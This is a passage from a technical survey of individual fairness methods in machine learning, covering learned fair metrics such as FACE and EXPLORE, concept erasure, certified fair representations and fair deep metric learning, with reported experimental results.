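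Applicants 2 and 3 are then about 2 apart, so the Lipschitz condition no longer limits how differently the lender treats them. EXPLORE made the distance large because a large distance makes the label "not comparable" nearly certain. As with noisy triplet answers, the scale depends on how reliably people judge, and the designer still has to convert it into differences in treatment. FACE keeps the original embedding's scale, which also has no particular connection to fair treatment.

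### How clean the comparable groups must be

FACE can use a whole group of comparable items in one calculation. EXPLORE works pair by pair and can't take full advantage of large groups, since a group of 1,200 items contains 719,400 pairs. FACE therefore gives more precise estimates when the members of a group differ only in sensitive ways. If they also differ in relevant ways, FACE may remove a relevant direction, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error. EXPLORE works better with such mixed groups. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE where people can supply consistent groups, and EXPLORE where there is less agreement about who is comparable.

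They also proved a bound on FACE's error, measured as the most that the learned K and the true one can disagree about any vector of length 1. The bound has two terms. One is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The other is a bias that stays the same however much data the designer collects:

b = 1 / (ρ − 1).

Here ρ is the variation in the weakest sensitive direction divided by the largest variation that relevant attributes and noise together produce in any direction. Both are variations within comparable pairs.

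If ρ is 4, b is 1/3. Two people whose embeddings differ by 1 in a purely sensitive direction should be at distance 0, but even with unlimited data FACE could place them as much as 1/3 apart. The bias term is informative only when ρ is above 2, because two projections can never differ by more than 1 on this measure. If ρ is 1.5, for example, b is 2. In the loan example, ρ would be about 75 and b about 0.014 if the three pairs were typical.

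The bound covers the worst case, so FACE can still work when b is large. If the relevant differences are perpendicular to the sensitive directions and smaller than the sensitive differences, FACE finds the sensitive directions with enough data, even when ρ is 1.5. But a designer can't measure ρ directly, because it depends on the unobserved A and B. The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the correct k and that sensitive and relevant differences are unrelated within comparable pairs.

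The corresponding theorem for EXPLORE has no bias term, so quadrupling the number of labelled pairs roughly halves the error. However, the theorem assumes that the judges' labels follow the formula above exactly.

### Tests on word embeddings

Word embeddings pick up stereotypes from their training text. The word embedding association test, which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, is a common way to measure them. To test whether male names are closer to career words and female names to family words, an analyst scores each name by its average cosine similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words. The effect size, which can't exceed 2, is the difference between the average male and female scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores across all the names. To judge significance, the analyst shuffles the names between the two sets many times and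 counts how often the shuffled sets produce a larger difference.

Mukherjee and colleagues ran ten such tests with ordinary similarity and then with similarity under each learned matrix. For FACE, they treated 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as one comparable group, because a tool for screening CVs, for example, should treat all names alike. For EXPLORE, they used 50,000 pairs of these names as comparable pairs, and 50,000 pairs of positive and negative words as incomparable ones. The table gives the effect sizes, with † marking those statistically significant at the 5% level.

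| Association | Original | EXPLORE | FACE, k = 3 | FACE, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.58† | 1.41† | 1.59† | 1.27† |
| Instruments/weapons with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.46† | 1.44† | 1.48† | 1.49† |
| Mental/physical disease with temporary/permanent | 1.54† | 1.31† | 1.56† | 1.68† |
| European-/African-American names with pleasant/unpleasant, test 1 | 1.36† | 0.62† | 0.17 | 0.33 |
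| The same, test 2 | 1.49† | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| The same, test 3 | 1.31† | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Male/female names with career/family | 1.69† | 0.25 | 1.24† | 0.53 |
| Mathematics/arts with male/female terms | 1.50† | 1.34† | 1.35† | 1.16† |
| Science/arts with male/female terms | 1.05† | 0.65 | 0.72† | 0.30 |
| Young/old people's names with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.00† | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.16† |

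The first three associations are part of what the words mean, and both methods preserve them. The other seven are unwanted. EXPLORE and FACE with k = 50 each removed five of the seven, meaning that the effect was no longer significant in the test. Two earlier debiasing methods removed none.

Five of the seven unwanted associations involve names, which both methods had learned to treat as interchangeable, so the two tests on academic subjects are better evidence of whether the benefit extends to other words. In those tests, EXPLORE and FACE with k = 50 both removed the association of science and arts with gender but left the one for mathematics and arts, with effect sizes of 1.34 and 1.16. An earlier method, which removes a gender direction found from pairs such as "he" and "she", reduced that effect to 0.84. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding gendered terms to the words treated as comparable.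 EXPLORE's success on science is also uncertain, because an effect of 0.65 remains and the test has only eight words on each side, so it could easily miss a real association.

Removing more directions did not always help. Removing 50 directions instead of 3 cut the career and family effect from 1.24 to 0.53, but raised the effect for young and old people's names from 0.50 to 1.16, above its original value. With k = 10, FACE removed only three of the seven associations. A designer who checked only race and gender would choose 50 directions and miss the larger age effect.

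The names provided information about race and gender without anyone labelling them by either. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses a similar idea for a model that predicts how helpful an answer is. It uses the text of people's profiles to estimate which directions to remove, without labels for the sensitive attribute. This works only if the profiles carry information about the attribute, and here too someone has to choose how many directions to remove.

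### What a nonlinear model can recover

A year before FACE, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that debiasing methods of this general kind mostly hide bias. They examined two methods for removing gender from word embeddings. The first sets each neutral word's component in a gender direction to zero. The second trains a new embedding that concentrates gender in one coordinate, which the user can drop.

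Both methods leave most distances between words almost unchanged, because they remove only one direction out of hundreds. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender association, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to predict the association of the other 4,000. They also sorted the 1,000 most strongly associated words into two clusters, without giving the clustering algorithm any gender information.

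| Accuracy in recovering gender association | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| First method, classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| First method, clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Second method, classifier | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Second method, clustering | 100% | 85.6% |

They worry that a system for ranking CVs could learn to favour words associated with men without ever using the gender direction.

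These numbers don't apply directly to FACE, which can remove 50 directions. Recovering an attribute also doesn't prove that a fair metric has failed. In the loan example, the repayment record reveals something about group membership, which is allowed under invariance but not under independence. Individual fairness depends on whether comparable people are still far apart, and they may well be. A woman who captained a netball team and a man who captained a rugby team could be equally good candidates, but if FACE has learned only from names, it won't necessarily remove the difference between the two sports.

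FACE also relies on its linear model, in which a change in a sensitive attribute moves everyone's embedding in the same few directions. If the direction depends on a person's other features, the differences within comparable pairs spread over many directions. FACE must then either keep some of these directions or remove so many that it also loses relevant information.

### The cost of removing everything

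Researchers in concept erasure, the study of how to remove an attribute from an existing embedding, usually aim to make the embedding independent of the attribute. *LEACE* (2023) introduced what is now the standard linear method. It makes the smallest change to the embeddings that leaves a linear model unable to predict the attribute better than a constant guess. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear model is unable to do so exactly when every group has the same average embedding. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes only one direction, which it chooses after rescaling the data.

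Two groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half of group S has a score of −1, the other half has 1, and everyone in T has 0. The averages are equal, so no linear model can do better than a constant guess, but a rule that checks whether the score is 0 identifies every person's group. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) measures linear and nonlinear leakage separately for this reason, and warns that its results on linear leakage do not guarantee complete removal.

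A projection can also hide a sensitive attribute from nonlinear models if it removes enough dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use the same kind of projection as FACE but choose it to make the groups' entire distributions match. They tested it on short biographies, embedded in 768 dimensions by the language model BERT. A nonlinear classifier could recover gender from the original embeddings with 99.4% accuracy. To lower this to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% achieved by guessing, they had to reduce the embeddings to 150 dimensions, which also lowered accuracy at predicting a person's profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. They also reduced 300-dimensional embeddings of tweets to 15 dimensions. A classifier could still identify the writer's dialect, which the dataset uses as a proxy for race, with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

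Nonlinear methods can preserve more. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that classifiers could still predict gender or race from embeddings produced by the best earlier methods, with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing. Their method, Obliviator, changes the embedding in small steps, each reducing a measure of nonlinear dependence on the attribute, until the classifiers' accuracy is close to that of guessing.

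*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to compute a new embedding and another to reconstruct the original from the new embedding plus the person's gender. A penalty discourages the new embedding from carrying any information about gender, while the reconstruction encourages it to keep everything else. On the BERT biographies, the new embedding predicts profession with about 74% accuracy and gender with about 56%. The paper reports profession accuracies for Obliviator of 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

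How much erasure reduces accuracy depends heavily on the method, and also on the embedding. Akbari and colleagues found that with embeddings from DeepSeek, a larger language model, Obliviator could remove gender with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting professions if it had the profession labels. They take this as a sign that the trade-off seen with BERT comes partly from how BERT mixes gender with profession, and does not necessarily reflect how the two are related in the world.

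The guarantee that Simai and colleagues prove requires perfect reconstruction and perfect independence, and it assumes that everything worth keeping in the embedding is unrelated to the attribute. They warn that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", since a sensitive attribute can be entangled with content the task needs.

### Erasure can separate similar people

For individual fairness, the effect on distances matters as much as the leakage. A projection can only shrink distances, so FACE never places two people further apart than in the original embedding. Nonlinear erasure does not guarantee this.

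*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) measured how well erasure preserves neighbourhoods in a word embedding. Its method predicts each item's group, then applies a different transformation to each group to make the groups' distributions the same. After it removed gender, words kept only 19% of their original nearest neighbours, defined as the closest 1% of the vocabulary, compared with 13% and 10% for two earlier nonlinear methods. Yet the method's new distances agreed with human ratings of word similarity as well as the original distances did (a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.70). Some of the lost neighbours may have been close only because of gender, but the ratings cover too few word pairs to confirm this.

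Predicting the group first is risky for people who are atypical of their group. In Saillenfest's tests on artificial data, the method moved misclassified points in roughly the opposite direction to the one intended. A woman whose CV resembles those of most men could therefore end up far from people she was close to in the original embedding.

Linear erasure can also separate similar people, as subtracting each group's average did with the repayment records earlier. *LEACE* includes a variant, for when everyone's attribute is known, that shifts each group so its average matches the overall average. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding places applicants who would repay at 1 and those who would default at 0. If the groups are the same size, and 90% of S and 60% of T would repay, the group averages are 0.9 and 0.6. The variant lowers everyone in S by 0.15 and raises everyone in T by 0.15, so applicants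 from S and T who would repay are now 0.3 apart. The ordinary version of LEACE, which doesn't use the group label of the person it is applied to, keeps them together by placing every applicant at 0.75, but this loses all the information about repayment.

He and colleagues proved that the conflict is general. If applicants who would repay have the same average embedding m₁ in both groups, and those who would default have the same average m₀, then the averages of S and T differ by 0.3 × (m₁ − m₀), because their repayment rates differ by 0.3. Making the group averages equal requires m₁ = m₀, and then a linear model can't use the embedding to predict repayment. So if the task and the attribute are related, an embedding that is useful to a linear model can match the groups' averages overall or within each outcome, but not both.

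The effect appeared in hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A check across all patients did not reveal this, because a classifier predicted chest tubes less well from the embeddings than it could have from the diagnosis alone.

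Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages separately among patients with the condition and patients without it. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear models had lost under LEACE, while leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. This is closer to individual fairness if people with the same outcome count as comparable, although it still matches averages rather than individual pairs. Fitting it requires labels for both the outcome and the sensitive attribute, whereas FACE needs only a group of people who ought to be treated alike.

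## Training encoders that place similar people close together

Erasure modifies an embedding after the encoder has been trained. A designer who controls the training can instead require the encoder to place two people close together whenever they are close under the fair metric. Any classifier later built on the embedding will then treat those two people similarly, as long as small changes in the embedding cause only small changes in its output.

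Let f be the encoder and h a classifier that turns an embedding into an approval probability. Suppose f stretches the fair metric by at most c, so that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ c d(x, y), and h changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then, for every pair of people,

|h(f(x)) − h(f(y))| ≤ L ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

≤ L c d(x, y).

The whole system satisfies the Lipschitz condition if L × c is at most 1. Logistic regression assigns an embedding z the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·z)), and its L is a quarter of the length of the weight vector w. A lender can therefore use any weight vector of length up to 4 if the encoder's c is 1, or up to 2 if c is 2.

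The lender needs to know c but not the fair metric itself. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) divides the work among three parties. A data regulator decides who counts as similar, a data producer trains the encoder, and a data consumer, such as the lender, builds the classifier. Several consumers can share one encoder.

Only the product of L and c matters. If the producer halves every embedding, c halves, but the lender can double its weights and treat people exactly as before. Small distances between similar people therefore mean little unless something fixes the scale. An encoder that maps everyone to a single point has a c of 0 and is useless, so training has to keep the embedding informative as well as place similar people close together.

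An encoder trained without a fair metric may have no valid c, because comparable people can be at distance 0 under that metric, and no c is large enough if their embeddings differ even slightly. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) examined admissions files that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had embedded as vectors of about 1,000 numbers. Altering an application to indicate gender strongly changed its embedding, which changed the score a model predicted from it.

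A linear model could also predict the applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 50%. The changed scores are more direct evidence of a problem because, as with word embeddings, predictability alone doesn't show unfairness.

### Prototypes and preserved distances

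The first learned encoders for this purpose date from 2013. Dwork's framework assumed that someone would supply the metric, and it gave no rule for people outside the original dataset. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, tried to solve both problems by learning a set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as people's features. The encoder assigns person x to prototype v_k with probability

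exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, v_j)),

and these probabilities are the person's embedding. The distance d gives each feature a weight that the algorithm also learns.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype, the error in reconstructing people's features from the prototypes, and the error in predicting the outcome. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities, so if the groups' averages match, their average scores match too.

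That is demographic parity, and it can conflict with treating comparable people alike. In the loan example, group S contains only applicant 1, and group T contains applicants 2 and 3. Perfect parity requires applicant 1's probability for each prototype to equal the average of the other two applicants'. If applicants 1 and 2 share an embedding, applicant 3 must share it too, and the embedding no longer distinguishes a good repayment record from a bad one. Zemel and colleagues had no separate term for comparable pairs and relied on the encoder to give people with similar features similar embeddings.

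Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, dropped the parity term and kept the prototypes. They wanted the distance between two embeddings to match the distance between the two people's non-sensitive features:

|d(φ(x), φ(y)) − d(x*, y*)| ≤ ε,

where φ is the encoder and x* is person x's record without the sensitive attributes. Their loss adds up the squared mismatches over all pairs, plus the reconstruction error. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, this requirement also keeps dissimilar people apart. But it counts proxies in full. Applicants 1 and 2 differ by 0.7 in their neighbourhood scores, and iFair would try to preserve that difference. Lahoti and colleagues wrote that strong correlates of race, such as location, should ideally count as well, but that specifications of sensitive attributes usually leave them out.

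Their results show that consistency can be a misleading measure, because a classifier that can hardly tell people apart also scores well on it. They measured consistency by comparing each person's prediction with those of the ten nearest neighbours on non-sensitive features. On census data, a classifier using all the original features had an AUC of 0.77 and a consistency of 0.90. With settings chosen to balance the two measures, the method of Zemel and colleagues scored 0.76 and 0.92, and the better-known variant of iFair, which starts with almost no weight on sensitive attributes, scored 0.65 and 0.93. When they chose settings for consistency alone, it rose to between 0.95 and 1.00 across three datasets, but AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.53.

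### Pairs of equally deserving people

People can also specify directly whose embeddings should be close. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) record such judgments in a fairness graph, which links pairs of people judged equally deserving. For example, successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning. A recruiter may know that two candidates, one from each field, are equally strong without being able to write a formula that compares their citation counts.

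If judges can't compare people across groups, they can rank the members of each group separately. The designer then links people who fall in the same part of their own group's ranking, such as the top tenth.

The encoder is linear, z = Vᵀx, and training minimises

(1 − γ) Σ Wᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σ Fᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

Here Fᵢⱼ is 1 if the fairness graph links i and j, and 0 otherwise. Wᵢⱼ is positive if the two have similar features, so the first sum helps preserve neighbourhoods in the original data. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the judgments count. The columns of V must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, which stops the encoder from shrinking everything to zero.

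An eigenvector calculation solves this exactly. It adds up the squared differences between linked people along each direction in feature space and keeps the directions with the smallest totals. Suppose a judge links applicants 1 and 2, γ is 1, and the embedding has one dimension. The pair's squared difference is 0 in repayment record and 0.49 in neighbourhood score, so the encoder keeps repayment record. FACE instead removes the directions in which comparable people differ most. The two methods give identical distances when γ is 1 and they use the same pairs and keep the same number of directions.

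The loss doesn't reward keeping dissimilar people apart. Suppose the lender also records which branch each applicant visited, and all three visited the same one. Every linked pair then has the same branch, so the encoder could keep the branch instead of the repayment record and place everyone at the same point. If γ is below 1, this gives a lower loss than keeping the record, because the record separates applicants 2 and 3, who are neighbours in the data. A designer can delete a constant column, but large datasets often contain combinations of columns that barely vary.

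Lahoti and colleagues tested the pairwise encoder on the task of predicting which of 1,993 US communities were violent. They collected residents' safety ratings for about 1,500 of the communities and linked those with the same rating. Competing methods received the ratings as extra features in the training data. Only the pairwise encoder made predictions for linked communities more consistent than the original features did, but it somewhat reduced AUC and consistency between communities with similar features. Consistency between linked communities was 68% with all the ratings and 59% with a tenth of them.

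The encoder also produced almost equal rates of "violent" predictions for majority-white communities and the rest, although the data labelled 35% of majority-white communities and 86% of the others as violent. The bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* implies that exactly equal rates would mean misclassifying at least a quarter of one group. Whether those are really mistakes depends on whether the residents or the labels are right. Lahoti and colleagues warn that residents tend to see their own neighbourhoods as safe.

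On COMPAS data, the researchers linked people using the software's risk scores, with no new human judgments. They ranked Black defendants and all other defendants separately, then linked people at the same rank, regardless of their actual risk. The encoder again gave the two groups almost equal rates of positive predictions, but this is expected because linking people by their rank within each group pushes the encoder toward equal rates. It treated linked pairs about as consistently as the other learned encoders did.

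How much the judgments reduce accuracy depends on whether they agree with the labels. In an artificial admissions dataset, one group had inflated test scores, and both the judgments and the true labels corrected for this. Here, the pairwise encoder gave a higher AUC than the original features. With judgments for about 600 of 360,000 pairs, it reached 90% consistency and an AUC of 95%, close to the best possible.

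### A certificate for one person

The pairwise loss reduces an average, so a particular person can still end up far from someone equally deserving. Ruoss and colleagues wanted a proof for each individual. Verifying a model does not make it fairer, as Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction*, so Ruoss and colleagues first train the encoder for fairness and then check the result.

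The regulator writes a logical rule for who is similar. For example, two people might count as similar if they match on every categorical attribute except race and differ by at most α on every numerical one. For a person x, the rule defines a set S(x) of everyone similar to x, including people who appear in no dataset. For each x′ in that set, training applies the penalty

max(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ − δ, 0),

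where ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any single coordinate and δ is a limit agreed between producer and consumer. The algorithm searches for the x′ that violates the limit most, adjusts the encoder to reduce that violation, and repeats. An ordinary prediction loss keeps the embedding useful.

Training can leave some violations, so the producer then calculates ε, the exact distance from f(x) to the furthest embedding of anyone in S(x). An optimisation solver can find this maximum, even though S(x) is infinite, because the encoder is a small neural network built from linear pieces. The producer passes f(x) and ε to the lender. If the lender can prove that its classifier makes the same decision for every embedding within ε of f(x), everyone similar to x gets the same decision as x. The lender doesn't need the similarity rule or the person's original file to do this.

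A similarity rule might ignore neighbourhood and treat two people as similar if their repayment records differ by at most 0.05. Say the encoder outputs only the repayment record, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. Applicant 1, at 0.8, gets a certificate because everyone between 0.75 and 0.85 is approved. Someone at 0.52 doesn't get one, because a similar person at 0.48 is refused.

Even with a better encoder, any cutoff separates some similar people. A similarity rule with no numerical tolerance avoids this problem because it only requires the classifier to ignore certain attributes. Using similarity rules based only on categorical attributes, Ruoss and colleagues certified all test subjects on four of six datasets and 99.8% on a fifth.

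The next table gives their results for the harder rules, which also allow numerical differences. The ordinary encoder has the same design but no fairness penalty.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary | Certified, fair | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Adult census | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
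| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| German credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Law school | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

The gain was largest on the health data, at 72.6 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy. On German credit, accuracy fell by 6 points. The law school figure is low partly because the researchers gave the fairness penalty little weight there. A missing certificate doesn't prove unfair treatment, because the lender checks a whole box around f(x), and some embeddings in the box may not belong to anyone in S(x).

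The health encoder also worked for new tasks. Ruoss and colleagues added a reconstruction loss so the embedding would keep more information, then trained classifiers for five diagnoses that the encoder had not been trained to predict. These classifiers were 72% to 75% accurate, and between 86% and 98% of people had certificates.

Each certificate covers only the people similar to one given person. Zhang and Sun call this local individual fairness, whereas global individual fairness covers every possible input. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's rule for who counts as similar. If the rule lets race vary but requires neighbourhood to match, applicants 1 and 2 would not count as similar, so a lender could hold certificates for both and still treat them differently.

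### Similar faces

A logical rule can define similarity for a table of attributes but not for photographs, because two pictures of the same face in different light can differ in almost every pixel. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) describes similar faces using Glow, a generative model that turns an image into a code and can turn the code back into exactly the same image.

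To vary skin tone, they find a direction a in the space of codes along which faces become paler or darker. If z is the code of a photograph, the faces treated as similar to it have codes z + t·a, where t lies between −ε and ε. These codes form a line segment, but moving along it changes the pixels in complicated ways.

A second network, R, maps these codes to the embedding. Its loss combines prediction error with the largest distance between R(z) and the embedding of any similar face, which the algorithm estimates from random points on the line. A reconstruction term is optional. The networks are too large for the solvers that Ruoss and colleagues used, so the proof relies on random noise instead:

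1. The producer adds noise to the position on the line many times and computes an embedding each time. It uses the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them. A theorem then limits how far this centre can move between similar faces. Call the limit d₁.
2. The consumer adds noise to the embedding many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. Another theorem gives a distance d₂ within which this answer can't change.
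3. If d₁ is smaller than d₂, all the similar faces get the same answer.

Because both steps use random samples, the certificate carries a small probability of error, which more sampling can reduce.

Peychev and colleagues tested the method on detecting smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They compared it with ordinary training and with augmentation, which adds generated similar faces to the training data. They found the direction a in two ways. In the first, they subtracted the average code of faces without the attribute from the average code of faces with it. In the second, they trained a linear classifier to detect the attribute and used the direction at right angles to its boundary. The table gives the percentage of test faces with a certificate.

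| Attribute varied | Averages: ordinary | Averages: augmented | Averages: fair encoder | Boundary: ordinary | Boundary: augmented | Boundary: fair encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6 | 12.2 | 98.0 | 34.0 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Youth | 38.2 | 43.0 | 98.8 | 73.1 | 90.3 | 97.9 |
| Blond hair | 3.4 | 9.4 | 94.7 | 71.4 | 88.8 | 98.8 |
| Heavy make-up | 0.4 | 13.7 | 91.3 | 11.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
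| Skin, youth and hair together | 0.0 | 3.6 | 86.5 | 23.7 | 82.2 | 98.7 |

Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of ordinary training, which classified about 86% of the faces correctly. The fair encoder had the most certificates in every row, but its advantage over augmentation depends heavily on which direction is used. For pale skin, the advantage is 86 points with the direction from the averages and 8.5 points with the direction from the boundary.

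The difference between averages includes everything that tends to go with an attribute. If pale-skinned people in the photographs smile more or wear different make-up, moving along that direction changes those things too, and the classifier has to ignore them all. The boundary direction may carry fewer such correlations. The two settings used different step sizes, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But by choosing a direction, the designer decides who counts as similar, much as they would by choosing a causal model.

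The researchers left out CelebA's "male" attribute to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, so these tests don't cover gender. For race they used FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, and varied the direction for Black faces. When the task was to sort people into three age ranges, the share of faces with certificates rose from 0% to 90.8%, and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. With all nine age ranges, 65.9% of the faces had certificates.

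These certificates cover only faces that Glow can generate along the chosen line. A real person's face that is similar except for darker skin may not lie on that line, in which case the proof does not cover it. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their method does not guarantee group fairness.

### Spreading a few judgments over a graph

Certificates need a rule or a generative model that covers everyone. When only a few similarity judgments exist, an alternative is to guess the missing ones. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, do this for data that already form a graph, such as a social network. Their encoder is a graph neural network, which computes each node's embedding from its own features and those of its neighbours. They measure unfairness as

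Bias = Σ Sᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²,

where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between nodes i and j. This is the same sum that the pairwise encoder uses for its judged pairs.

FairExpand alternates between two phases. It first trains the encoder to minimise prediction error plus λ times the bias over the known similarities. Then a second network uses the new embeddings to predict which other pairs are similar. FairExpand treats pairs without a judgment as unknown, because the absence of a link does not show that two nodes are dissimilar. It adds the pairs most likely to be similar, along with some random pairs, to the list of similarities and retrains the encoder. The main experiments repeat this 15 times.

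The method adds random pairs because the predictor otherwise adds links almost entirely among nodes that already have one. After the random additions, at least 40% of the nodes in the similarity graph were new. But the encoder also pulls the random pairs together, even though nobody has judged them to be similar, so some of the drop in bias may come from pulling everyone together. On the Coauthor graph, adding random pairs cut the bias from 5,141 to 2,780 and lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, from 0.82 to 0.78.

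The table compares FairExpand with an ordinary graph network and with InFoRM, an earlier method that uses only the known similarities and amounts to FairExpand's first phase.

| Graph | Ordinary: F1 | Ordinary: bias | InFoRM: F1 | InFoRM: bias | FairExpand: F1 | FairExpand: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 | 32,624 | 0.88 | 8,021 | 0.78 | 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 | 62,277 | 0.85 | 8,982 | 0.81 | 5,712 |
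| Flickr | 0.51 | 10,506 | 0.38 | 906 | 0.42 | 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 | 2,094 | 0.86 | 1,526 | 0.86 | 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 | 360 | 0.85 | 239 | 0.85 | 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 | 111 | 0.75 | 126 | 0.76 | 77 |

Salganik and colleagues combine the two measures in a balance score, weighting the share of F1 preserved at 70% and the share of bias removed at 30%. They report that FairExpand has the best balance on five of the six graphs. But when their formula is applied to the averages in the table, InFoRM scores higher than FairExpand on Amazon, Coauthor and Cora. On Amazon, the formula gives 0.90 for InFoRM and 0.88 for FairExpand, while the paper reports 0.69 and 0.73. Averaging over repeated runs could explain small discrepancies, but is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.21 for InFoRM. FairExpand's advantage is clearer on Flickr and Citeseer, where it has both a higher F1 and a lower bias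 than InFoRM.

The bias measure also depends on the scale of the embeddings, so halving every embedding cuts it to a quarter without making anyone's treatment fairer. The pairwise encoder of Lahoti and colleagues, which Salganik and colleagues also tested, had a bias of 0.00 on Cora but an F1 of only 0.37. No person judged any of these similarities. The experiments treated the similarity of the nodes' features as the truth and hid most of it, so they tested whether the method could fill in a known pattern. That may be easier than predicting what people think is fair.

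### Why deep metric learning alone is not enough

Deep metric learning trains neural networks to put similar items close together, usually without any fairness requirement. Developers use it for image search and face recognition. Most methods learn from class labels, such as the identity of the person in a photograph. A standard one takes an anchor image a, a positive image p from the same class and a negative image n from a different class, and minimises the triplet loss

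max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m).

The loss is zero when the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin m. Embeddings usually have length 1, which fixes the scale.

"Similar" here means "in the same class", and the network learns this better for some classes than for others. Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, built a benchmark called finDML to measure the difference. It has three definitions of a fair embedding, each of which compares groups:

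- K-close fairness means that a random member of each group has the same chance of finding an item of its own class among its k nearest neighbours.
- Alignment means that the average squared distance between items of the same class is equal for every group, and so is the average for items of different classes.
- Uniformity means that each group's embeddings spread equally well over the available directions.

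They tested 11 methods. In one experiment on photographs of 200 bird species, they removed 90% of the training images for 50 randomly chosen species, trained an encoder, and compared those species with the rest. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its embeddings, using the full, balanced set of images. The table gives the gaps between the two groups of species, in percentage points, for two of the methods, with a control in which the encoder's training data were balanced too.

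| Measure | Margin loss, balanced | Margin loss, imbalanced | Triplet loss, balanced | Triplet loss, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour has the same class | 1.7 | 21.2 | 1.9 | 15.9 |
| Recall of the later classifier | 36.0 | 42.4 | 35.7 | 45.9 |
| Accuracy of the later classifier | 1.4 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 17.9 |

Dullerud and colleagues highlight gaps of up to 21% in the embeddings and 45.9% in the later classifiers. The second number, a gap in recall, overstates the effect of the imbalance, because the recall gap was already 35.7 points with balanced data. They suspect the gap with balanced data comes from how they averaged recall over classes. The accuracy gap is better evidence, since it grew from 1.6 points with balanced data to 17.9 with imbalanced data.

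Balancing the later classifier's training data did not close the gap in any setting tested. If the encoder gives two rare species the same embeddings, more photographs of them won't help a classifier that uses only those embeddings. In a similar experiment with cars, gaps appeared even when the encoder's training data were split 40 to 60 rather than evenly. A lender who starts with a poor encoder therefore can't count on better loan data to correct the problem.

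### A second embedding for the sensitive attribute

Dullerud and colleagues' remedy is PARADE, short for Partial Attribute De-correlation. It trains two embeddings on top of one shared network. For the main embedding, the triplets use the classes that matter for the task. For the other, positives share a sensitive attribute, such as skin tone, and negatives differ in it. The combined loss is

L(task) + α L(sensitive) − ρ C,

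where C measures the correlation between the two embeddings, and α and ρ are weights. A small additional network tries to find as much correlation as it can, while the encoder, which receives the same signal with its sign reversed, learns to remove it. After training, the designer discards the sensitive embedding and uses only the main one.

The method deliberately removes only some of the information about the sensitive attribute from the main embedding. The shared network still has to learn the attribute for the second embedding, so some information about it can reach the main one. Dullerud and colleagues recommend choosing the weights that give the best results for the worst-off group.

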